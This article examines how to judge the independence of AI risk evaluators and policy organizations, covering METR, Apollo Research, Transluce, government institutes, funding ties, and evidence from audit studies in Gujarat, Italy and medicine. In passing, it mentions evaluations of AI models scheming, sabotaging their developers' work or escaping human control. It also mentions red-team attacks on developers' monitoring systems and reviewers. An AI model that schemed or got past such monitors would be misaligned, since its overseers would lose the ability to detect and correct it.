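# How to judge the independence of AI risk evaluators and AI policy organizations

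## What does independence mean for an AI evaluator or a policy organization?

An AI evaluator tests an AI model, or examines the safety practices of its developer (the company that built it), and reports what it found. A policy organization is a think tank, research institute or advocacy group that seeks to inform or change AI policy. Governments use the work of both because few officials can test an advanced model themselves, and developers have a stake in the results. An outside body is independent to the extent that its judgment is not influenced by the interests of a developer or anyone else who gains from a particular answer. Full independence is rare because evaluators need access to developers' models and internal data, and policy organizations need donors, who often hold firm views on AI.

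METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems, examined internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On 5 November 2026 it published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research. Within a month, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, had summarised the results for British members of Parliament.

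On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026), the British government body that tests advanced models, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter on the growing risks. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog's summary of the letter, reports that the institute used METR's estimate alongside its own test results and OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures about their own research. The next day, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI development might soon involve little or no human input (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

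Members of Parliament could not check the doubling. METR had disclosed at the start of its report that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full text. White refused on 4 December, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic says it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but this is weak support for them because the company would also have agreed with an evaluator that had deferred to it, so anyone deciding how far to rely on the doubling still has to decide how far to trust METR.

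### The organizations, and three kinds of work

METR belongs to a small group of nonprofit evaluators. Commercial firms do similar work for a fee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Governments also run their own institutes. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited tests by the AI Security Institute in a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). In those tests, the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Benchmark makers such as Epoch AI write standard sets of problems, and developers quote their models' scores on them. Think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI publish analysis and proposals, while advocacy groups such as ControlAI campaign for a particular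 outcome.

People from most of these camps also write together. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has nearly fifty authors, including some from METR, Epoch AI, several think tanks and the commercial testing company UL Solutions.

The work divides into evaluation, audit and advice. An evaluation measures something, such as how often a model completes a hacking task. An audit checks a claim or practice against a standard, and the auditor needs enough access to check it and a duty to report the result to someone besides the company. Advice is a view on what to do. The type of organization is a poor guide to which of these a document contains.

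Usage is looser than this. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats "audit" as another name for a formal evaluation. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term for rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, leaves auditing and regulatory compliance out of its account of third-party assessment. In that account, outside assessors may confirm a developer's own tests, try different methods, or add expertise and staff when the developer runs short. An outsider who fills in for missing expertise or staff is closer to a contractor than to a check on the company, yet in all three cases the developer could truthfully report that an outside body had taken part in testing its model.

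In 2024, METR asked people not to describe it as having audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* calls that early work informal pilots or research collaborations. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of it, so METR had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform a decision to release. The team that tested GPT-4, then part of the Alignment Research Center, also could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a specific task) and never had the version that OpenAI released.

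Much of that has changed. In October 2025 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, after seeing both redacted and unredacted drafts (METR, 2025). METR lists among its 2026 work a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a three-week exercise in which a staff member attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", which makes its members embedded evaluators.

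This is much nearer to an audit, but there is still no settled standard to audit against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thought the science did not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. An AI evaluator therefore often has to choose the standard as well as apply it, whereas a financial auditor can rely on accounting rules. This leaves the evaluator more room for judgment, and so leaves more room for others to influence that judgment.

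### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have long distinguished independence in fact from independence in appearance. An evaluator is independent in fact when the interests of others do not sway its judgment, and independent in appearance when an informed outsider would see no good reason to doubt that judgment. An evaluator can have one without the other. A tester who owns shares in a developer may still write a fair report, while a tester with no visible ties may slant one out of friendship or ambition. A conflict of interest is a tie that could reasonably be expected to bias a judgment, so finding one does not prove that the judgment was biased.

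In 2026, British officials had to deal with possible conflicts of interest at a research funder, the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its chair, Matt Clifford, planned to take a job at Anthropic. According to a letter from the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), officials assessed whether they could sufficiently mitigate the "actual or perceived conflicts of interest". In August they agreed on safeguards, including that Clifford would take no part in decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic. The safeguards limited what he could do as chair but could do much less about how the arrangement looked. The job became public on 2 September, and Clifford resigned as chair four days later, not wanting the new role to "distract from the vital work that ARIA does".

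Independence in fact determines whether a report is honest, but it is a state of mind that a reader in government cannot inspect. Appearance matters too because the reader can inspect contracts, shareholdings, funding and career histories. However, strict rules about appearance have a drawback that may be serious in AI. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few outside organizations can do rigorous assessments, and many of the people with the right skills learned them at developers or alongside their staff. Rules that barred everyone with a past tie would leave evaluators who looked more independent but found fewer problems.

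### Finding a problem and reporting it

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo put this trade-off into a formula in a 1981 article, *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*. DeAngelo defined the quality of an audit as the probability, as the market assesses it, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. In symbols,

$$\text{quality} = P(\text{discover}) \times P(\text{report} \mid \text{discovered}).$$

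The chance of discovery depends mainly on competence: skill, time, tools and access. DeAngelo measured independence by the chance that an auditor reports a breach once it has been discovered. The phrase "as the market assesses it" matters because buyers of audits cannot observe either probability and, like the reader, have to estimate both from appearances.

Suppose two hypothetical evaluators test a model with a serious flaw. One works inside the developer and has an 80% chance of finding the flaw, but only a 50% chance of reporting it, because of its contract and its hope of being invited back. Its quality, meaning the chance that it both finds and reports the flaw, is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The other tests the public product and has no ties to the developer. It has a 45% chance of finding the flaw and a 95% chance of reporting it, so its quality is 0.43. The two are about equally useful, but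 the insider needs freedom to publish and the outsider needs access. Better testers who raised the insider's chance of finding the flaw to 90% would increase its quality only to 0.45. If it were as free to publish as the outsider, its quality would rise to 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The outsider would reach the same figure with the insider's access.

In METR's early pilots, testers were unlikely to discover a problem or report it, because they saw too little and had no right to publish. Closer access has since made discovery more likely, but the developer sets the conditions for that access, and those conditions can make reporting less likely.

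DeAngelo's definition fits AI imperfectly. An evaluator that would rather not find a problem can choose easier tests or stop early, so a lack of independence lowers the chance of discovering a problem as well as the chance of reporting it. The definition also doesn't account for false alarms. An auditor with a nervous client is under pressure to stay silent, but an AI evaluator whose donors or staff expect catastrophe may feel pressure to report a danger that the evidence doesn't support, even if it is entirely independent of the developer.

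### Channels of dependence

Pressure on an evaluator or a policy organization can come through at least five channels:

- Income. A developer that pays for a report can hire someone else next time, and a donor can stop giving. METR takes no money from AI companies; the funding of the others varies.
- Other business. A firm that evaluates a developer may also sell it consulting or build products on its models, and those contracts can be worth far more than the evaluation.
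- Access. Developers mostly decide who sees unreleased models and internal records, and can be less generous to a critic. This reaches government bodies too: the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) counts the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British policy.
- Personal finances and careers. Staff may own shares in a developer, live with someone who works there, or hope to work there themselves.
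- Shared beliefs. Founders, staff and donors may hold the same convictions about how dangerous AI is, and then nobody needs to apply any pressure. METR states openly that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and that view plausibly affects which questions its researchers think worth asking.

Under Anthropic's test of independence, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. If read strictly, the operational requirement is hard for any embedded evaluator to meet, because its work stops if the developer withdraws access.

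A government institute is not on the developer's payroll, but it answers to ministers and can acquire a reputation of its own to protect. The AI Security Institute itself reported some of the AI agent incidents that Narayan described to Parliament in September 2026.

### A matter of degree

With this many channels, each stronger or weaker from one project to the next, "independent" works better as a scale than as a yes-or-no label. METR reviewed two sections of the same Anthropic risk report within about two weeks, on quite different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For *Review of the "Risks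 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), the evaluators saw extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

The later terms are better for readers, even though more text was redacted under them in the companion report on AI acceleration. A company that can veto a whole review can suppress a conclusion without readers knowing, whereas a redaction that the evaluator may disclose at least lets them see where text is missing. METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. It accepted that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator controlled by the company would probably not have published that. This is only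 modest evidence of independence, because METR agreed with Anthropic on the main question, and outsiders never see the criticisms that an evaluator decides not to make.

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". At each higher level, auditors rely less on the company's word, and at the top level they could rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the upper two not yet feasible. The scale measures confidence in an audit's conclusions, so it reflects the auditor's competence and access as well as independence.

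### Findings and recommendations

How much independence a reader should demand also depends on the kind of statement. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is factual, and a second team could test it with the same data. White's letter to Parliament moves from that finding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. The case for that limit also depends on a forecast of what faster improvement would lead to, a view of whether the limit would work, and a judgment about how much benefit to give up for how much safety. Someone could therefore accept METR's number and still oppose the limit.

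A reader can judge the independence of a finding by asking whether the evaluator would have published the opposite result if the data had supported it. This test works poorly for a recommendation, because an advocacy group exists to argue for its view and nobody expects it to publish the opposite. For recommendations, it is more useful to ask who gains if the government agrees, and whether the cited facts can be confirmed without relying on the organization's word. Many risk reports mix findings and recommendations. "Catastrophic risk was low" sounds like a measurement, but it includes a judgment about how much risk counts as low.

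The paper by Brundage and colleagues also contains both factual claims and recommendations. It claims that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts, which a reader can check. It also recommends that governments write auditing requirements into their procurement rules, and several of the paper's authors work for organizations that could do the auditing. Their interest doesn't make the recommendation wrong, but it is a good reason to look for support from people who would gain nothing from it.

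## Who pays the organizations that evaluate AI models?

Developers still run most of the published tests of their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), covers every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish with a model to report its tests and known risks. The study matched each evaluation to the organization behind it and to that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, and at most 166, or about two per system card, came from outsiders. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards, and some take money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

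The researchers also found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders recurs across these evaluators, and that the funding is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance. For example, if ten evaluators each had two funders drawn at random from a pool of twenty, the average funder would back one evaluator, and the probability that at least one funder would back six or more would be about 3 in 1,000. Chance would therefore be a poor explanation if one funder did back six.

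Few donors are interested in testing AI models, so we would expect funding to be more concentrated than chance alone would produce. This concentration doesn't show that a funder changed a finding. It still matters because agreement between evaluators with the same funder is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected ones. Several evaluators would also lose income at once if their shared funder lost interest or disliked their findings.

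The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines twelve evaluation projects, has a similar limit because the contracts are secret, so "not documented" there means "unreported, not absent". METR sorts its information, including information about funding, into six confidentiality levels, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Such gaps could distort the ICML results. Funding would look more concentrated than it is if gifts from many small donors were missing, and evaluators would look more independent than they are if payments from developers were missing. Developers also write the system cards, so the count leaves out any outside evaluation that a developer chose not to cite.

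### Donations and free computing

Donations provide most of METR's funding. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organization TED. METR also lists among its funders foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. It earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the European Union's AI regulator, on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. METR therefore has to persuade donors to renew their grants, but a developer that disliked one of its reports would have no fee to withhold.

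METR lists its donors without amounts, so readers can't tell whether losing any one of them would hurt it. Epoch AI, which makes benchmarks, publishes more detail. Epoch AI's *Funders* itemises gifts of $70,000 or more, including five from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, between March 2025 and October 2026. Those five total $34.6 million, of which $22.7 million arrived in October 2026. Readers can tell from these figures that Epoch AI would struggle without Coefficient Giving. METR might be just as dependent on a single donor, so Epoch AI's figures don't establish that it is the more dependent of the two.

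The AI Security Institute is one of METR's donors and also its partner. The institute's November letter to the prime minister drew on METR's estimate, so an official who treats the two as separate sources should know that the institute helps fund METR. This is no reason to think either is wrong, but an assessment from a third body with no such tie would add more independent evidence.

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it does accept what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small pieces of text that developers count to charge for the use of their models. The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, so accepting them is much like accepting cash. Gyges is sure METR would never resell its tokens, but thinks they would sell for many millions of dollars.

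The resale value of the free tokens that AI developers give METR matters less than what METR would have to do if it lost them, which depends on how it uses them. When METR uses free tokens to test the developer's own model, it is much like an auditor who works in the client's offices without paying rent. METR also uses free tokens for general research and engineering, which subsidizes the whole organization. If a developer withdrew that subsidy, METR would have to buy the tokens or do less research. Several developers supply tokens, so each has less influence over METR. Still, METR could settle much of the argument by publishing what each developer's tokens would have cost and how that compares with its budget.

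### Gifts from developers' employees

In an earlier fundraising appeal, Elizabeth Barnes of METR said it was open to donations from people who work at AI developers, provided they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. Barnes gave this openness as one example of the "conflicting incentives" from which METR was not immune. METR no longer accepts gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to its donation page. That wording also seems to cover employees who give through a charitable account.

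The change probably costs METR money, because employees of AI companies are among the people most likely to understand what METR does and to have money to give. In the same appeal, Barnes said that hiring was the central constraint on METR's work, and that fundraising limited hiring because AI companies offer the same researchers "skyrocketing" pay. A rule that costs an organization money is better evidence that it takes independence seriously than a rule it could adopt for free.

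Unlike METR, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and builds tools for understanding them, accepts money from AI company employees. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. It received nothing from the companies themselves. METR's present rule would have required Transluce to turn away this 38% of its revenue, while the old rule would have allowed the money as long as none of the donors was a senior decision-maker.

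How much this matters depends partly on who the donors are. An Anthropic employee who donates to an outside evaluator may be worried about the company's models and want them examined rigorously. The gifts were unrestricted, and Transluce accepts no funding that would give a funder editorial control. However, an employee who owns shares in the company would lose money if a damaging report lowered their value, and may identify with colleagues whose work the report criticises. If fifty employees supplied the 32%, Transluce could offend several and carry on, but if one person supplied it, offending that person could lose Transluce almost a third of its budget. Transluce's policy includes the percentages but not the number of donors.

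An evaluator that gets five times as much money from Anthropic's staff as from OpenAI's has a reason to go easier on Anthropic, and perhaps to be harder on OpenAI. Any Transluce report that compares the two companies therefore calls for extra care. Readers can take that care because, when Transluce publishes findings about a system, it discloses whether it has received funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or the employees of either.

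The 38% is also a minimum for money linked to developers, because Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. The figure would exclude someone who left Anthropic in June with a large shareholding and gave in July, though that donor's wealth would depend on Anthropic as much as before.

Transluce's policy also lets it charge developers for evaluations if it discloses the payment and requires the developer to disclose it too. As of 3 November 2026, it had done no paid evaluations. Its 13 November post *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will work inside OpenAI to review the company's internal alignment tests. If OpenAI pays for that or any later work, Transluce will need to satisfy a developer as well as its donors.

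### Investors and customers

Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, meaning they covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. It began as a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that takes legal responsibility for a project's money. Its early funding was largely philanthropic. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a grant of $2,178,700, which followed an earlier one in June 2023. Apollo later received money from the AI Safety Fund for work on monitors that detect scheming. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, announced that award in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

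In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. The venture capital firm 50Y led its first investment round, joined by Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson and others. Apollo said demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard for a nonprofit to meet at scale. Philanthropy still pays for part of its governance work and some research.

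The investment is meant for a separate product team, whose main product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents and lets companies enforce rules on them. Apollo planned to sell first to companies "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage", which describes the developers it evaluates. Its evaluations appear in the system cards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and several Claude models, according to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a profile of Apollo's chief executive. In September 2026, after a similar pilot with Anthropic, Apollo tested OpenAI's automatic reviewer for coding agents by attacking it. Apollo is now helping OpenAI fix the weaknesses it found (Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes both projects). In November it announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of their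 work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

Apollo now has to satisfy more people than METR does, because its investors want growth and it needs customers to renew. A developer might buy both evaluations and monitoring tools from Apollo, so Apollo could lose both kinds of business by offending one company. Apollo's announcement includes no revenue figures, so outsiders can't tell how serious that loss would be. If banks and software firms bought most of the Watcher subscriptions, Apollo could become less dependent on developers than it was as a nonprofit.

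Selling to those firms would give Apollo a different incentive. A company that sells protection against misbehaving agents gains when people believe that agents misbehave, so Apollo's commercial interest could favour alarming results about models in general while discouraging harsh criticism of a particular customer.

Apollo has reserved some board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo is the first. Mission directors hold a third of the votes, with one seat on the present board of three and two if the board grows to six. Apollo's announcement mentions no veto, and without one the other directors could outvote them, though the company would find it hard to explain a mission director's resignation in protest.

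For consulting firms such as Accenture the dependence is simpler, because the developer is the customer.

### Public money

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government evaluators. Brundage and colleagues count both among the small set of bodies that test advanced models, and developers take part voluntarily. A public evaluator must therefore keep its government willing to fund it and developers willing to give it access to their models. Public funding doesn't remove developers' control over the terms of outside evaluation. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers have this control whether they pay for the evaluation or merely agree to it.

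Political pressure could push a government evaluator's findings either way. Maria Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that the White House favours letting the industry find ways to police itself. An official there told her that if the companies thought the situation so dire, they had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". An agency that answers to that administration might find it awkward to report that new rules are needed. After Burnham's remarks to Parliament in November, a British institute might find it equally awkward to report a reassuring result. These incentives don't show that anyone has altered a report.

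The strength of such incentives depends partly on how many years ahead the institute's budget is fixed, who can dismiss its director, whether ministers can hold back a report, and what the institute has promised developers in return for access. An institute that negotiates its budget every year and publishes at a minister's discretion would take a much larger risk by embarrassing a minister than one with a five-year budget and a legal duty to publish.

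Private donors also pay for work that public bodies use. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force that tests AI models for manipulation on behalf of the European AI Office. Another grant pays for tests that the nonprofit FAR.AI is developing for a consortium of the same office. It is therefore worth checking who paid for an evaluation even when a government publishes it.

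Private evaluators in the United States may soon depend on the government. Kalkar and colleagues describe a June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, under which CAISI, a federal agency, would be the main body licensing private organizations to assess advanced models for catastrophic risk. Those organizations would have to stay on good terms with CAISI to remain in business, regardless of who paid them.

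### Donors with money in AI companies

A developer's financial success can affect an evaluator's budget, even if the developer pays it nothing, when the evaluator's donors have invested in the developer. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities, which then fund organizations that call themselves independent evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and doubts that passing the money through a charity removes the influence.

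The main example of a funder is Coefficient Giving, which was launched by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They have supplied most of its money, largely through their foundation, Good Ventures. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Good Ventures has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, about 30–40% of all tracked funding. Gyges points out that Coefficient Giving's main funders are also investors in Anthropic. The Longterm Wiki entry *Dustin Moskovitz* reports that in 2025 the couple moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle. That figure needs confirmation from a primary record, but if it is right, the couple gave up a large personal gain.

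Their charitable work would still be exposed, because the shares would now help to determine how much there is to give away. The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that a donor provides a fraction $g$ of an evaluator's income and holds a fraction $a$ of its assets in a developer's shares, and that it cuts all its grants in line with its assets. If the shares lose a fraction $d$ of their value, then

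$$\text{fraction of income lost} = g \times a \times d.$$

Good Ventures had assets of $7.94 billion in 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. A $500 million stake would be about 6% of that. If Anthropic's shares became worthless, an evaluator that drew half its income from such a donor would lose 3% of its income (0.5 × 0.06). If the stake had first grown tenfold while the other assets stayed the same, it would make up about 40% of the total, and the evaluator would lose 20%. These figures are only illustrative because the stake may sit outside Good Ventures. The exposure was probably modest at the stake's 2025 value but could become large if Anthropic kept growing.

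The formula covers only what a donor can afford to give. A donor who resented a report could stop giving, and the evaluator would lose half its income whatever happened to the shares. It therefore matters more whether the person with the stake also decides which grants to renew.

Establishing an exposure of this kind can take several steps. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funders, but the fund's name doesn't show whose money it distributes. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* traces one award of $548,000 in 2025 to the investor Jaan Tallinn. A reader would still need to know how much of METR's income this was, what shares in AI companies Tallinn held at the time, and how much say he had over the award. Tax filings can help identify a foundation's holdings, but they don't cover shares that a donor owns personally. Bak-Coleman's sequel,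 *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), lists donors' undisclosed stakes among the gaps in AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent.

Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at RAND, a research organization, that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. A more ordinary explanation is that RAND had its own reasons to value METR's work, since the two were already partners in the project that the Audacious Project supported. Even a fully documented chain of funding from donor to evaluator would prove only a conflict of interest, not a biased report. Evidence of influence would have to be more specific, such as a condition in a grant agreement or a record of gentler verdicts on companies in which donors had invested than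 on rivals with similar problems.

Evaluators' exposure to AI company money through donors is likely to grow. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* quotes an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Semafor expects Coefficient Giving, a favourite of Anthropic's executives, to be one of the two main channels for that money. METR's ban would stop an Anthropic employee from giving to METR directly, but probably not from giving to a large grantmaker that later chose, on its own judgment, to support METR.

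## Does being paid by the party under review change what evaluators report?

Researchers have mapped who funds AI evaluators, but no published study appears to measure whether the money changes what evaluators report. Such a study would have to check reports against the truth and compare evaluators working under different payment arrangements. A trial of pollution auditors in India did both. When factories hired and paid their own auditors, as was usual, many reports were false. The same audit firms reported much more truthfully when the arrangement changed. The evidence from medicine and accounting is less clear, but the work studied is more like testing an AI model.

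### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and sends the readings to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But the factory chose and paid the auditor, and factories and auditors both said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Taking the readings cost more than that, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

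Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories, mostly textile plants, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 factories in a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the usual one. The new system made four changes:

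- Random assignment. The researchers drew an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool. Money raised for the study paid the auditor, so the factory did not.
- Fixed fees. Every audit in the first year earned 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly. Factories in the usual system paid about 24,000 on average.
- Repeat checks. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.

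In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories in the usual system, where auditors did not expect a check. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, including 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 59% over the limit and 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 84% of readings as compliant, compared with 56% in the repeat checks. Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could have run more cleanly that day, which might explain part of the gap but would not explain why so many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

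The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Roughly 30% of factories filed no audit in a given year, and adjusting for how they differed from the rest lowers the estimated reduction to 19 points. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system put 39% of particle readings in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

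The new system changed reports even when the auditing firm stayed the same, so an influx of more honest auditors cannot be the whole explanation. Some firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in 2010. When Duflo and colleagues compared the same firms' reports across the two systems, readings from factories in the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance.

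Factories responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' own research network. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because of how the regulator set penalties. It threatened to close factories or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. The effect on auditors' honesty is therefore better established than the size of the effect on pollution.

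### Which change made the difference?

The Gujarat trial tested all of the changes as a package, so it can't separate the effect of who paid from the effects of random assignment, the higher fee and the repeat checks. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on one another. Factories that could still choose their auditors would look for lenient ones even if a central pool paid the fee. Repeat checks alone would be a weak deterrent, because an auditor known for leniency would still win business. If the higher fee were the only change, auditors could simply keep the extra money. The trial therefore doesn't prove that moving the payment to a neutral body is enough.

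Two comparisons hint at the separate effects of the accuracy bonus and the repeat checks. The pollution levels that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Audit firms that had recently undergone a repeat check also reported more accurately at factories in the usual system, where there had been no repeat checks before. Neither comparison was randomized, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

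Italy offers a separate test of whether it matters who chooses the auditor. Mayors used to pick the auditors who reviewed their towns' budgets. A 2011 reform replaced this with random assignment, which began in each town when the current auditor's term ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that switched early with towns that had yet to switch. After the switch, spending on debt repayment rose by 9% and net budget surpluses by 8%, mostly because towns collected more property tax. The reform also brought in thousands of new auditors, who account for much of the effect in small towns. But finances improved in larger towns too, where only experienced auditors could serve.

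Before the reform, 57% of Italian auditors won a second term, and those who hoped for one had a reason to please the mayor. The gains were larger in towns where the outgoing auditor was in a first term and could still hope for reappointment, although Vannutelli treats this as only suggestive. The study is less direct than the one in Gujarat because Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the audits. Still, it makes it more plausible that control over the next appointment matters in its own right.

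Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. In Italy, however, large municipalities negotiated with the national government in 2019 and won back the power to appoint the heads of their audit committees.

### Drug trials: bias without false data

An auditor in Gujarat could lie about a number, but evidence from medicine suggests that a sponsor can get a favourable result even when every number is true. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 other studies found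 that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would.

The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. For harms, the ratio was 1.37, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so these data don't show whether sponsorship affects the reporting of side effects.

Company-sponsored studies did as well as other studies on most standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the bias behind the difference came from something these checks miss.

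Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), a report on the review, lists several possibilities, including how a sponsor frames the question, designs the study, analyses the data and decides what to publish. Suppose a company wants to show that its new painkiller is better than an older one. It could test the new drug against a low dose of the old one, measure pain after two hours because the new drug wears off by evening, and recruit patients who tend to respond well. The trial could be randomized, blinded and accurately reported, and still mislead a doctor choosing between the drugs at their normal doses. Checking the data would not reveal the problem, so the doctor would have to ask why the company chose that comparison.

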